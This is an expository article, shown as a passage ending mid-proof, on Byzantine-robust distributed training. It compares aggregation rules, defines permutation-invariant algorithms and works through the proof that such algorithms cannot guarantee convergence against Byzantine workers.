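# Why permutation-invariant aggregation cannot guarantee convergence against Byzantine workers

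## Distributed training with Byzantine workers

Byzantine-robust learning studies how to train one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may send wrong results. Each computer, or *worker*, uses the data it holds to compute how the model should change, and a central server combines the workers' results to update the model. Training on very large datasets requires dividing the work this way. In federated learning, where the workers are phones and other private devices, it also lets the data stay with their owners.

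Some workers will fail, for example because a process stalls, a chip corrupts a number, or somebody takes over a phone and reprograms it. Researchers call a worker *Byzantine* if it may send anything, whatever the cause. The term comes from the Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease posed in 1982 for computers that must cooperate even though some of them send false messages. An *honest worker* follows the protocol.

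The usual defence replaces the server's average with a more robust aggregate, such as a median. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) proved that if an algorithm ignores which worker sent which message, attackers can keep it away from the best model however long it trains, even when every honest worker draws from the same data. Nearly all the popular methods of the time ignored which worker sent each message.

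### The training loop

A model is a long vector of numbers, $x$. A loss function $f(x)$ measures how badly the model fits the data, and its gradient $\nabla f(x)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way, again and again. Computing the gradient over all the data is expensive, so in *stochastic* gradient descent each worker estimates it from a small random sample, a mini-batch. Round $t$ runs as follows:

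1. The server sends the current model $x_{t-1}$ to all $n$ workers.
2. Each honest worker $i$ draws a mini-batch, computes its stochastic gradient $g_i$ and sends it back. A Byzantine worker sends any vector.
3. The server turns the $n$ messages into one vector with an *aggregation rule* AGG, and sets $x_t = x_{t-1} - \eta\,\mathrm{AGG}(g_1,\dots,g_n)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

In ordinary training, AGG is the plain average, which a single attacker can manipulate. Suppose two honest workers send 2 and 4, and an attacker controls the third. To make the average −10, he sends −36, since (2 + 4 − 36)/3 = −10. To make it a million, he would send 2,999,994.

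Unequal weights do not help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, considered every rule of the form $\sum_i \lambda_i g_i$ with non-zero weights. One Byzantine worker, say number $n$, can make such a rule return any vector $U$ by sending

$$g_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n}\lambda_i g_i\Big).$$

The server could set $\lambda_n$ to zero, but it would first have to know which worker to exclude. According to *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017), averaging a random subset of the messages fails too, because the attacker in their model also sees the server's random choices.

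### What the attacker can do

At most $\delta n$ of the $n$ workers are Byzantine, with $\delta$ below one half, and the set of Byzantine workers is the same in every round. The attacker sees what the honest workers compute before choosing his own messages, and he can coordinate all the Byzantine workers. The server is reliable. It can tell the workers apart and typically knows $\delta$ or an upper bound on it, but it does not know which workers are Byzantine.

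Few real attackers would know this much. Assuming that they do makes a guarantee stronger, since a method that survives such an attacker also survives stalled processes and corrupted numbers. But an impossibility result that relies on the same assumption is less worrying if the attacker is unrealistic.

Some papers fix the set of Byzantine workers throughout training, but Chen and colleagues let the attacker pick different machines in each round. This difference matters because a worker's past messages are evidence about its future ones only if workers do not switch between honest and Byzantine.

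### Smoothness, convexity and two kinds of spread

Convergence proofs need some regularity in the loss. A function is *$L$-smooth* if its gradient changes at a limited rate:

$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\| \le L\|x-y\| \quad\text{for all } x,y.$$

It is *$\mu$-strongly convex* if it curves upward at least as much as a parabola of curvature $\mu$:

$$f(y)\ge f(x)+\langle\nabla f(x),y-x\rangle+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|y-x\|^2 .$$

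For the one-dimensional loss $f(x)=\tfrac a2x^2$ with positive $a$, both constants equal $a$. Strong convexity simplifies optimization because there is a single minimum $x^\star$ and the excess loss $f(x)-f(x^\star)$ is at most $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2/2\mu$. Neural network losses are not strongly convex, so the usual aim is only to find a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

Honest workers also disagree with one another, for two different reasons. Each worker $i$ has its own loss $f_i$, defined by its own data, and the training target $f$ is the average of $f_i$ over the honest workers only. *Gradient noise* is the variance of one honest worker's stochastic gradient around the true gradient of its own loss:

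$$\mathbb{E}\|g_i(x)-\nabla f_i(x)\|^2\le\sigma^2 .$$

*Heterogeneity* is the mean squared distance between the honest workers' true gradients and their average:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal G}\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f_i(x)\|^2\le\zeta^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal G$ is the set of honest workers.

Suppose there are two honest workers, each with two data points. At the current model, worker A's points give gradients 0 and 4, so its true gradient is 2. Worker B's points give 6 and 10, so its true gradient is 8. The gradient from a single random point differs from its worker's true gradient by 2, so the noise variance is $\sigma^2=4$. The two true gradients each differ from their average of 5 by 3, so the heterogeneity is $\zeta^2=9$. Now let each worker average 100 random draws, with repetition. The noise variance drops to 4/100 = 0.04. The heterogeneity stays at 9 for any batch size,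 because larger batches bring each worker's average close to its own true gradient, which is still 2 for A and 8 for B.

Larger mini-batches reduce the noise in honest workers' gradients, and Blanchard and colleagues proposed them to make the gradients accurate enough for their rule. Larger batches do not remove the differences between gradients, measured by $\zeta^2$, that arise when workers hold different kinds of data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) makes this point for data split by class, where one worker sees mostly one digit and another sees mostly a different one. When all honest workers draw from the same distribution, $\zeta^2=0$ and only the noise remains.

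### The standard aggregation rules

A small example with five workers, each sending one number, is enough to try out the aggregation rules. The four honest workers send 1, 2, 3 and 7, which average 3.25. The Byzantine worker sends 100, which raises the plain average of all five numbers to 22.6.

The simplest replacement is the *coordinate-wise median*, which takes the ordinary median of each coordinate $j$ separately:

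$$[\mathrm{CM}(x_1,\dots,x_n)]_j=\mathrm{median}([x_1]_j,\dots,[x_n]_j).$$

Here it returns 3. If the attacker sends −100 instead, it returns 2, and nothing he can send will push it outside the interval from 2 to 3. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, introduced gradient descent with this rule and with the *coordinate-wise trimmed mean*, which drops the $\delta n$ largest and $\delta n$ smallest values of each coordinate and averages the rest:

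$$[\mathrm{TM}(x_1,\dots,x_n)]_j=\frac{1}{n-2\delta n}\sum_{i\in U_j}[x_i]_j ,$$

with $U_j$ the workers whose values survive the trimming. In the example 1 and 100 go, and the mean of 2, 3 and 7 is 4.

The *geometric median* treats each message as a point in space and looks for the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\mathrm{GM}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\arg\min_v\sum_{i=1}^n\|v-x_i\| .$$

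The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the gradients. Minimizing the total squared distance would give the plain average, so all the robustness comes from not squaring the distances. For numbers on a line, the geometric median equals the ordinary median, so it also gives 3. Statisticians had long used it when Chen and colleagues applied it to Byzantine gradient descent. Their server averages the gradients in batches, then takes the geometric median of the batch averages. The geometric median has no closed-form formula, so the server has to approximate it by iteration.

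*Krum*, from Blanchard and colleagues, returns one of the messages unchanged. It gives each message a score, the sum of squared distances to its $n-\delta n-2$ nearest neighbours, and picks the lowest:

$$\mathrm{Krum}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=x_{i^\star},\qquad i^\star=\arg\min_i\sum_{j\in N(i)}\|x_i-x_j\|^2 ,$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of those neighbours. With five workers and one attacker each message has two neighbours. The scores of 1, 2, 3 and 7 are 5, 2, 5 and 41, the score of 100 is above 18,000, and Krum returns 2.

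Krum scores each message by its distance to only its near neighbours because two colluding workers could defeat a rule that picked the message closest to *all* the others. One would send a vector so remote that it drags the centre of all the messages away from the honest ones. The other would send that centre, which the rule would pick because it has the smallest total squared distance to the other messages. Krum ignores the remote vector, but it has to compare every pair of messages, so the server's work grows with $n^2$.

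Karimireddy and colleagues added *centered clipping* in 2021. It starts from a guess $v$ at the honest average and moves the guess by the average deviation of the messages from it, after shortening every deviation longer than a radius $\tau$:

$$v\leftarrow v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(x_i-v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i-v\|}\Big).$$

With a guess of $v=2$ and $\tau=2$, clipping changes the five deviations −1, 0, 1, 5 and 98 to −1, 0, 1, 2 and 2, and the guess moves to 2.8. The message 100 now moves the guess no further than a message of 4 would. By default, the server uses the previous round's result as its guess and clips once. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) object in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* that a suitable $\tau$ depends on $\sigma$, which nobody knows in advance, and that the theory also requires a starting guess of known accuracy.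 Karimireddy and colleagues concede the first point in the bucketing paper, though simple settings of $\tau$ worked well in their experiments.

### When a rule counts as robust

A useful definition of robustness must measure how close the server's output comes to the average it would have computed had it known which workers were honest. Immunity to attack is not enough, because a server that always outputs zero is immune to Byzantine workers but learns nothing, as Yin and colleagues note.

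Karimireddy and colleagues put it this way. Suppose the honest messages are independent and any two of them satisfy $\mathbb{E}\|x_i-x_j\|^2\le\rho^2$, and let $\bar x$ be the honest average. A *robust aggregator* returns a vector $\hat x$ with

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat x-\bar x\|^2\le c\,\delta\rho^2$$

for some constant $c$, as long as $\delta$ stays below a breakdown point $\delta_{\max}\le\tfrac12$. With no Byzantine workers, or with honest messages that all agree, the rule has to recover the average exactly. In between, the permitted error grows with the number of attackers and with the disagreement they can hide in. Both kinds of spread feed that disagreement: if workers send raw stochastic gradients, the squared distance between two of them, averaged over pairs, is of the order $\sigma^2+\zeta^2$. The bucketing paper later added that the rule must work without being told $\rho$, which rules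 out centered clipping as it stands.

For centered clipping, the 2021 proof gives $c=4000$ and requires $\delta\le0.1$. At $\delta=0.1$ this allows a squared error of $400\rho^2$, which is too large to be a useful guarantee in practice, though the paper states that its constants were not optimised. The paper also shows that no rule can improve on the dependence on $\delta\rho^2$ in general, even with infinitely many workers.

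Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaced this with a condition that has since become the common one, *$(f,\kappa)$-robustness*. The $f$ in the name is the number of Byzantine workers, here $\delta n$, and has nothing to do with the loss. A rule $F$ satisfies the condition if, for any $n$ vectors and *every* subset $S$ of $n-\delta n$ of them,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2\le\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2 ,$$

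where $\bar x_S$ is the average over $S$. The coefficient $\kappa$ plays the part of $c\delta$. There is no expectation and no assumption about where the vectors come from, so one can check a rule once and for all, away from any training run.

The condition must hold for every subset because the server cannot tell which workers are honest. In the example above, the server receives 1, 2, 3, 7 and 100, and cannot rule out that 100 came from an honest worker with unusual data and 1 from the attacker. The honest average would then be 28, and the median of 3 would be off by 25. The condition allows much of this error because the variance within that subset is also large (about 1,730, against a squared error of 625).

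The same ambiguity gives a lower bound on $\kappa$. Suppose $n-\delta n$ workers send 0 and the remaining $\delta n$ send 1. If the zeros are the honest messages, their variance is 0, so the rule must output 0. But the ones might be honest and $\delta n$ of the zeros Byzantine. The honest average is then $\delta/(1-\delta)$, and dividing the squared error of the output 0 by the honest variance gives $\kappa\ge\delta/(1-2\delta)$ for any rule. Allouah and colleagues compared the standard rules with this minimum. The formulas below are theirs, rewritten in terms of $\delta$, and use a slight variant of Krum that counts $n-\delta n$ neighbours for each message, including the message itself.

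| Rule | Proven $\kappa$ | $\delta=0.2$ | $\delta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any rule | $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Trimmed mean | $6\delta(1-\delta)/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 2.67 | 0.06 |
| Krum | $6(1-\delta)/(1-2\delta)$ | 8.00 | 6.06 |
| Geometric and coordinate-wise median | $4(1-\delta)^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 7.11 | 4.08 |

As the fraction $\delta$ of Byzantine workers falls, the trimmed mean's coefficient $\kappa$ shrinks with it, while the coefficients of the other rules barely change. This difference comes from the rules themselves rather than the proofs, because $\kappa$ is at least 1/3 for Krum and both medians whenever there is at least one Byzantine worker. The older $c\delta\rho^2$ definition follows only when $\kappa$ is proportional to $\delta$, so the trimmed mean is the only one of these rules that satisfies it without modification.

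The exact constants are less settled. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define the smallest valid $\kappa$ of a rule as a separate quantity and lower Krum's factor from 6 to about 5.83. They also give the first robustness proof for MultiKrum, which practitioners had long preferred. MultiKrum averages the several best-scoring messages instead of returning one. At $\delta=0.2$, when it averages $n-\delta n$ messages, their bounds put its coefficient between 1.33 and 4.43.

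### Convergence and the error floor

Here, an algorithm *converges* if its error goes to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. The error is the excess loss $f(x_T)-f(x^\star)$ for strongly convex problems and the squared gradient norm for other problems. An algorithm that doesn't converge has an *error floor*, an error that remains however long training runs, but it may still produce a decent model.

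A bound of Allouah and colleagues shows what a floor looks like on paper. If the workers compute exact gradients ($\sigma^2=0$) and the server uses an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, the squared gradient norm of the model they select is at most

$$4\kappa\zeta^2+\frac{4L\,(f(x_0)-f^\star)}{T},$$

where $f^\star$ is the lowest value of the loss. Put in $\kappa=0.1$, $\zeta^2=1$ and $L(f(x_0)-f^\star)=10$. The bound is 0.8 after 100 rounds and 0.404 after 10,000, and it never passes below 0.4.

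With stochastic gradients a second permanent term appears. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, analyse the loop above with any $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, and for heterogeneity of at most $\zeta^2$ their bound on the average squared gradient norm is of the order

$$\frac{f(x_0)-f^\star+\sigma^2}{\sqrt T}+\kappa\sigma^2+\kappa\zeta^2 .$$

Noise appears in two terms. The $\sigma^2$ in the first term is also present in training without attackers, where a fixed step size keeps the model fluctuating around its target and smaller steps reduce the fluctuation. The term $\kappa\sigma^2$ does not contain the step size, so smaller steps do not reduce it.

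An upper bound with a term that does not vanish is not proof that the error stays above zero, because a better analysis or algorithm might remove that term. Proving it requires a lower bound. An algorithm can remove the term from noise, but the term from heterogeneity remains for every algorithm unless the workers' data have more structure. A small $\kappa$ does not ensure that the error vanishes either, because both definitions limit only the error of a single round, and the errors of successive rounds can all point the same way.

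## What it means for an algorithm to be permutation-invariant

When attackers push the model in the same direction round after round, the biased messages keep coming from the same workers. A server can use this pattern to identify the attackers only if it tracks which worker sent each message. Permutation-invariant algorithms do not track this, and the impossibility theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues covers all of them.

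### The definition

Write $g_{i,s}$ for the gradient of worker $i$ in round $s$, which for a Byzantine worker can be any vector. After $t$ rounds the output of an algorithm ALG is a function of all these vectors. Under Definition B of the 2021 paper, the algorithm is *permutation-invariant* if

$$\mathrm{ALG}\begin{pmatrix}[g_{1,1},\dots,g_{n,1}]\\ \vdots\\ [g_{1,t},\dots,g_{n,t}]\end{pmatrix}=\mathrm{ALG}\begin{pmatrix}[g_{\pi_1(1),1},\dots,g_{\pi_1(n),1}]\\ \vdots\\ [g_{\pi_t(1),t},\dots,g_{\pi_t(n),t}]\end{pmatrix}$$

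for all permutations $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t$ of the $n$ workers. In words: shuffle the gradients of each round among the workers, in a different way each time if you like, and the algorithm still returns the same model.

The definition allows a separate shuffle in each round, which matters because using the same shuffle in every round would only rename the workers. An algorithm could then keep a detailed record of every worker and still satisfy the definition, because each record would move intact to a new name. Separate shuffles can mix the records, so that worker A's gradient from round 2 ends up in the same record as worker B's gradient from round 1. For three workers and two rounds, there are 6 renamings but 36 combinations of separate shuffles.

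A shuffle in round 1 does not change the gradients that honest workers compute in round 2. Those gradients depend on the model produced by round 1, and because the condition holds after any number of rounds, that model is the same with or without the shuffle.

### Memoryless algorithms are invariant if their rule is symmetric

An aggregation rule is permutation-invariant, or *symmetric*, if its output does not depend on the order of its $n$ inputs. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean are symmetric because they sort the values first. The geometric median is symmetric because it minimizes the sum of distances to all inputs, and a sum does not depend on order. Krum is symmetric as long as the server does not break ties by worker number.

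An algorithm is *memoryless* if each update uses only the current round's messages, as in the basic training loop. A memoryless algorithm with a symmetric rule is permutation-invariant. To see why, suppose we run it twice from the same $x_0$, once on the original gradients and once on the shuffled ones. If both runs have the same model $x_{t-1}$ after $t-1$ rounds, then in round $t$ the rule receives the same vectors in both runs, only in a different order. It therefore returns the same aggregate, and both runs move to the same $x_t$. By induction, the two runs agree in every round.

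Karimireddy and colleagues remark that any memoryless method is permutation-invariant, which is slightly too strong. A server that always follows worker 1 and discards the other messages is memoryless but not invariant. This server still cannot guarantee convergence, because worker 1 may be Byzantine.

Many permutation-invariant algorithms have memory, but descriptions of the theorem often obscure this. In their conference talk, Karimireddy and colleagues state it for "memory-less" algorithms. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), which adapts the Muon optimizer to Byzantine workers, describes the lower bounds as limits on "memoryless, permutation-invariant" methods when the workers' data differ. Both descriptions are narrower than the 2021 result. Its definition of permutation invariance covers algorithms with memory, and the failure does not depend on workers having different data, as Tupitsa,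 Almansoori and colleagues point out in *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (2023).

### Two histories that an invariant algorithm cannot separate

Three workers, A, B and C, each send one number in each of two rounds. Here are two possible histories:

| Worker | History 1: rounds 1, 2 | Average | History 2: rounds 1, 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | ½ |
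| B | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | ½ |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In both histories, each round contains a single 1 and two 0s. History 2 is history 1 with A's and B's numbers swapped in round 2 only. Definition B allows this swap, so a permutation-invariant algorithm must return the same model for both histories.

The averages in the table do differ. A server that averages each worker's numbers and then takes the median of the three averages gets 0 from history 1 and ½ from history 2.

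Two rounds are not much evidence against A, but suppose history 1 continues for ten rounds, with A always sending the 1. If all three workers were honest and drew from the same distribution, then given exactly one 1 per round, the chance that the same worker sent it every time would be $1/3^9$, or one in 19,683. A server that kept per-worker averages would have good reason to suspect A. An invariant algorithm would still have to return the same model as if the 1s had been spread evenly over the three workers.

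### A symmetric rule inside an algorithm that is not invariant

With worker momentum, each worker sends a running average of its own gradients,

$$m_{i,t}=(1-\beta)\,g_{i,t}+\beta\,m_{i,t-1},$$

starting from $m_{i,0}=0$, and the server applies its usual rule to these averages. Take $\beta=\tfrac12$ and the median. In history 1 the workers send ½, 0, 0 in the first round and ¾, 0, 0 in the second, and the median is 0 both times. In history 2 they send ½, 0, 0 and then ¼, ½, 0. The second median is ¼, so the two histories now lead to different models.

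The median is still symmetric, since it returns ¼ for the messages ¼, ½ and 0 in any order, but the messages now depend on the gradients in a different way. Definition B is about gradients, and anyone who applied it to the messages instead would wrongly classify worker momentum as invariant. So a server does not need a new aggregation rule to leave the invariant class. Farhadkhani and colleagues, for instance, prove their guarantee for worker momentum with any of six rules.

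It also makes no difference which machine stores the averages. The workers could send raw gradients and the server could keep $n$ running averages, one for each worker. The Byzantine workers would lose no power. For example, with $\beta=0.9$, a Byzantine worker can move its average from 0 to 10 by sending 100.

An algorithm with worker momentum is still permutation-invariant if the server takes the plain average of the momenta. The average of the workers' running averages equals the running average of their average gradient, and shuffling the gradients within a round does not change that round's average. In the example, both histories give ¼ in round 2. To break invariance, the server has to combine the momenta nonlinearly, such as by taking their median.

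### Memory has to belong to individual workers

The induction for memoryless algorithms used very little about the model $x_t$. Let $s_t$ stand for everything that the machines carry from one round to the next: the model, any past aggregates, any stored messages. If

$$s_t=\Phi_t(s_{t-1};\,g_{1,t},\dots,g_{n,t})$$

and $\Phi_t$ is symmetric in the $n$ gradients, the same argument shows that shuffling never changes $s_t$. The algorithm is then invariant, however much it stores. A server could archive every gradient of the whole training run, but without the senders' names its archive for the two histories above would be identical.

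Worker momentum escapes because its state contains a separate entry $m_i$ for every worker, and a shuffle puts gradients into different entries. The main cases sort as follows:

| Algorithm | What it carries over besides the model | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean or Krum on raw gradients | nothing | yes |
| Momentum kept by the server | one average of past aggregates | yes |
| Centered clipping on raw gradients | the previous aggregate | yes |
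| Random bucketing on raw gradients, then a symmetric rule | nothing | in distribution |
| Variance reduction with a shared estimate | one gradient estimate for all workers | yes, if the definition is adapted |
| Worker momentum with a median | one average per worker | no |
| Reputation scores | one score per worker | no |
| Variance reduction with gradient tables | one table per worker | no |

**Server momentum** smooths the sequence of aggregates, $u_t=(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{AGG}(g_{1,t},\dots,g_{n,t})+\beta u_{t-1}$. The rule merges the messages before momentum is applied, and later averaging cannot recover which worker sent which message. Server momentum therefore stays in the permutation-invariant class, unlike momentum computed separately for each worker.

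Centered clipping is the more surprising case because it uses history, taking the previous aggregate as its guess. But all workers share that guess. With a first guess of 0 and a clipping radius of ½, it returns 1/6 and then 2/9 for both histories. Karimireddy and colleagues place it among the failing permutation-invariant methods in an experiment on the image dataset CIFAR-10, where its accuracy dropped clearly under an attack spread over many rounds. The claim in their abstract that methods which ignore history fail is therefore too narrow, since methods that use history can also fail if they don't keep it separately for each worker.

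Bucketing is random, so the definition needs a small extension. In the version of Karimireddy and colleagues, the server applies a uniformly random permutation to the messages, splits them into groups of at most $s$, averages each group and passes the averages to an ordinary aggregation rule. For any one permutation, the output can depend on who sent what, because that decides which messages share a group. But a uniformly random permutation applied after any fixed shuffle is still uniformly random, so if the server draws a new one every round, shuffling the gradients doesn't change the probability distribution of the output. With three workers and groups of two, for example, the single 1 ends up alone in its group with probability 1/3, whoever sent it. Invariance of the distribution is enough for a theorem about expected error. The full algorithm in the bucketing paper lacks even this invariance,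 because the workers send momenta.

Reputation schemes keep a score for each worker and give low-scoring workers less weight. If the server adds up each worker's distance from the median, the totals are 2, 0, 0 in history 1 and 1, 1, 0 in history 2. Karimireddy and colleagues list such schemes among the few methods their theorem does not cover. They also list Byzantine SGD, a 2018 algorithm by Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li that works only for convex problems.

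Two methods in the table use variance reduction. In Byrd-SAGA, by Wu and colleagues, each worker stores a past gradient for every data point it holds and uses these to correct new gradients. The corrections depend on that worker's own past, so the method is not invariant once the server combines the results with a geometric median. Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, replace the stored gradients with a single gradient estimate that all workers share. In most rounds, each worker computes gradients at the new and previous models on the same mini-batch and sends the difference, which the server adds to the shared estimate before aggregating. Swapping only one of the two gradients between workers would change the differences, so Gorbunov and colleagues adapt the definition to keep each worker's gradients together when they are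 swapped. Their method is invariant under this definition, yet it converges when the workers have the same data. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem relies on persistent gradient noise and the noise in their method shrinks to zero.

Leaving the invariant class does not guarantee convergence either. Karimireddy and colleagues tested Safeguard, a method by Allen-Zhu and colleagues that uses each worker's past to decide whom to exclude. Four of ten workers behaved well until a chosen round and then sent enormous random vectors. Safeguard applied their update once before excluding them from the next round on, and training did not recover. Tupitsa and colleagues found a milder limit when they added worker momentum to a method for min-max problems, where some parameters minimise a function that others maximise. Accuracy improved in their experiments, but they could prove convergence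 only to a neighbourhood of the solution, which only larger batches shrink.

### Identities have to persist

Per-worker memory helps only if each worker keeps the same identity across rounds and stays either honest or Byzantine throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if the set of Byzantine workers can change every round, their lower bound applies to *all* algorithms. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) shows that worker momentum can fail even when only one of three workers is Byzantine at any time. The attacker moves to the next worker before the previous one's running average has recovered, so all three averages stay biased.

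If messages reach the server without names, the server cannot keep scores or averages for individual workers, so any algorithm that relies on the server's own records of raw gradients becomes permutation-invariant. Worker momentum still works, because each honest worker can average its own past gradients and the server's rule never uses names. The system must still ensure that nobody sends more than one message per round. Honest workers must also take part in more than one round, because a phone that joins only once has no past gradients to average.

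Secure aggregation is a greater obstacle. This cryptographic protocol gives the server the sum of the messages but none of the individual ones, so the server can compute neither a median nor Krum. If the workers send their momenta, the server receives only their sum, and the algorithm is again permutation-invariant for the same reason as with the plain average. Karimireddy and colleagues remark that centered clipping is compatible with secure aggregation, since a single clipping step per round is often enough. Each worker could clip its own deviation from the previous aggregate, and the server would need only the sum. But the server could not check that a Byzantine worker had clipped, and a single unclipped message can control the sum. The protocol would also need a proof that each hidden message is short enough.

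An attacker who creates fake identities, known as a Sybil attack, can undermine the assumptions in two ways. One who controls 10 of 100 workers can register 100 more and control 110 of 200, and no aggregation rule works against a majority. The attacker can also stay in the minority and replace each identity with a new one once its record looks suspicious. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification. That is realistic for a group of hospitals or a company's own data centre, but much harder for a project that anyone with a computer can join.

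## The impossibility theorem, its proof and its assumptions

Even if every worker keeps one identity throughout training, no aggregation rule can recover the honest average exactly from a single round of messages. The theorem shows that permutation-invariant algorithms cannot average away the resulting error over many rounds.

### The limit on a single round

Suppose the honest messages are drawn independently from one distribution with mean $m$, and the expected squared distance between any two of them is at most $\rho^2$. Every aggregation rule then has cases in which its output's expected squared distance from $m$ is of the order $\delta\rho^2$ (Theorem III of the 2021 paper). Karimireddy and colleagues adapted this result from robust statistics, where Lai, Rao and Vempala had proved similar bounds in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (2016).

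The proof compares two situations. In the first, all $n$ workers are honest, and each sends $\rho/\sqrt\delta$ with probability $\delta/2$ and 0 otherwise, so the mean is $\rho\sqrt\delta/2$. In the second, every honest worker sends 0. The attackers draw a random number from the distribution of how many workers send $\rho/\sqrt\delta$ in the first situation, and that many attackers send $\rho/\sqrt\delta$.

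This works as long as the number does not exceed $\delta n$, the number of attackers. Its mean is only $\delta n/2$, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $\delta n$ with probability at most one half. So with probability at least one half, the server receives the same collection of values in both situations. Knowing who sent each value doesn't help the server, because there are no earlier rounds to compare and any $\delta n$ of the workers might be Byzantine. The server therefore has to give the same answer in both situations, although the correct answers are $\rho\sqrt\delta/2$ and 0.

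With 300 workers, $\delta=0.12$ and $\rho=1$, about 18 send 2.89 and the rest send 0. The true mean is 0.173 if all workers are honest and 0 if the large values are forged.

The paper's theorem states that the error is at least $\delta\rho^2$, but the proof establishes this only up to a constant factor. The squared distance between the two right answers is $\delta\rho^2/4$, so a rule that outputs their midpoint has a squared error of $\delta\rho^2/16$ in both situations. Since the messages may coincide only half the time, the proof guarantees an expected squared error of $\delta\rho^2/32$ in at least one situation. The number of workers does not appear in this bound.

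Attackers can hide a bias of order $\sigma\sqrt\delta$ within the honest noise in each round, as *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* explains informally. This bias does harm because they can point it in the same direction every round, which keeps it from averaging out over time.

### The theorem for many rounds

Theorem II covers any permutation-invariant algorithm, run for $t$ rounds with gradient noise of at most $\sigma^2$. If

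$$\delta n\ge 4(1+\ln t),$$

then there is a $\mu$-strongly convex problem, with at most $\delta n$ Byzantine workers, on which the algorithm's output $x_t$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)]-f(x^\star)\ \ge\ \text{constant}\cdot\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

Karimireddy and colleagues leave the constant open. Working through their proof carefully gives 1/96.

### Two problems that produce the same messages

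The proof, in Appendix B of the paper, extends the one-round trick to a whole training run. It uses two easy problems, both one-dimensional parabolas. Let $p=\delta/6$ and $G=\sigma\sqrt p$.

In the *all-honest problem*, every worker is honest and the loss is

$$f_H(x)=\tfrac\mu2x^2-Gx .$$

Its gradient is $\mu x-G$ and its minimum lies at $G/\mu$. Each worker's stochastic gradient takes one of two values:

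$$g(x)=\begin{cases}\mu x-\sigma/\sqrt p & \text{with probability }p\quad\text{(rare)}\\ \mu x & \text{with probability }1-p\quad\text{(ordinary)}\end{cases}$$

The rare value lowers the average by $p\cdot\sigma/\sqrt p=\sigma\sqrt p=G$, so the stochastic gradient is unbiased. Its variance is $\sigma^2(1-p)$, just within the permitted $\sigma^2$.

In the *attacked problem*, the loss is

$$f_A(x)=\tfrac\mu2x^2 ,$$

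with its minimum at 0. The honest workers compute $\mu x$ exactly, without any noise. There are $\delta n$ Byzantine workers. In each round $s$ they draw a number $C_s$ from the binomial distribution with $n$ trials and success probability $p$, which is how the number of rare gradients varies in the all-honest problem. Then $C_s$ of them send the rare gradient $\mu x-\sigma/\sqrt p$ and the others send the ordinary one. If $C_s$ is larger than $\delta n$, they all send the rare gradient, but the imitation has failed.

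Suppose it never fails. We can match each run of the all-honest problem with a run of the attacked problem that has the same numbers $C_1,\dots,C_t$. Both runs start from the same model. If they have the same model before round $s$, the server receives $C_s$ rare gradients and $n-C_s$ ordinary ones in both. The runs differ only in who sends the rare gradients, which can be any worker in the all-honest problem but is always someone from the same group of $\delta n$ workers in the attacked problem. Shuffling the gradients within each round removes this difference, so an invariant algorithm returns the same model in both runs. By induction, the runs agree to the end. For a randomized method, the outputs have the same distribution.

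### Why the imitation rarely fails

The attackers fail only if some $C_s$ exceeds $\delta n$, which is six times its mean $np$. Chernoff's bound limits how often a sum of independent coin flips lands far above its mean. For any $\gamma\ge2$,

$$\Pr[C_s>(1+\gamma)np]\le e^{-\gamma np/2}.$$

We set $\gamma$ to the larger of 2 and $2(1+\ln t)/(np)$. The exponent $\gamma np/2$ is then at least $1+\ln t$, so the probability is at most $1/(et)$, which is less than $1/(2t)$.

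It remains to check that $(1+\gamma)np$ is at most $\delta n$. If $\gamma=2$, it equals $3np=\delta n/2$. Otherwise it equals $np+2(1+\ln t)$. The first term is $\delta n/6$, and the second is at most $\delta n/2$ by the theorem's condition, so the sum is at most $2\delta n/3$.

By the union bound, the probability that a bad event happens in at least one of the $t$ rounds is at most the sum of the probabilities for each round, which is below $t\cdot 1/(2t)=1/2$. The two runs therefore coincide for all $t$ rounds with probability at least one half.

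### From identical runs to an error floor

Let $x$ be the model that both runs return when they coincide. Its excess losses on the two problems add up to

$$\frac\mu2\Big(x-\frac G\mu\Big)^2+\frac\mu2x^2\ \ge\ \frac{G^2}{4\mu},$$

with equality when $x$ lies exactly halfway between the two minima. Since the runs coincide at least half the time, the two *expected* excess losses add up to at least $G^2/8\mu$. At least one of them is therefore no smaller than

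$$\frac{G^2}{16\mu}=\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{96\mu}.$$

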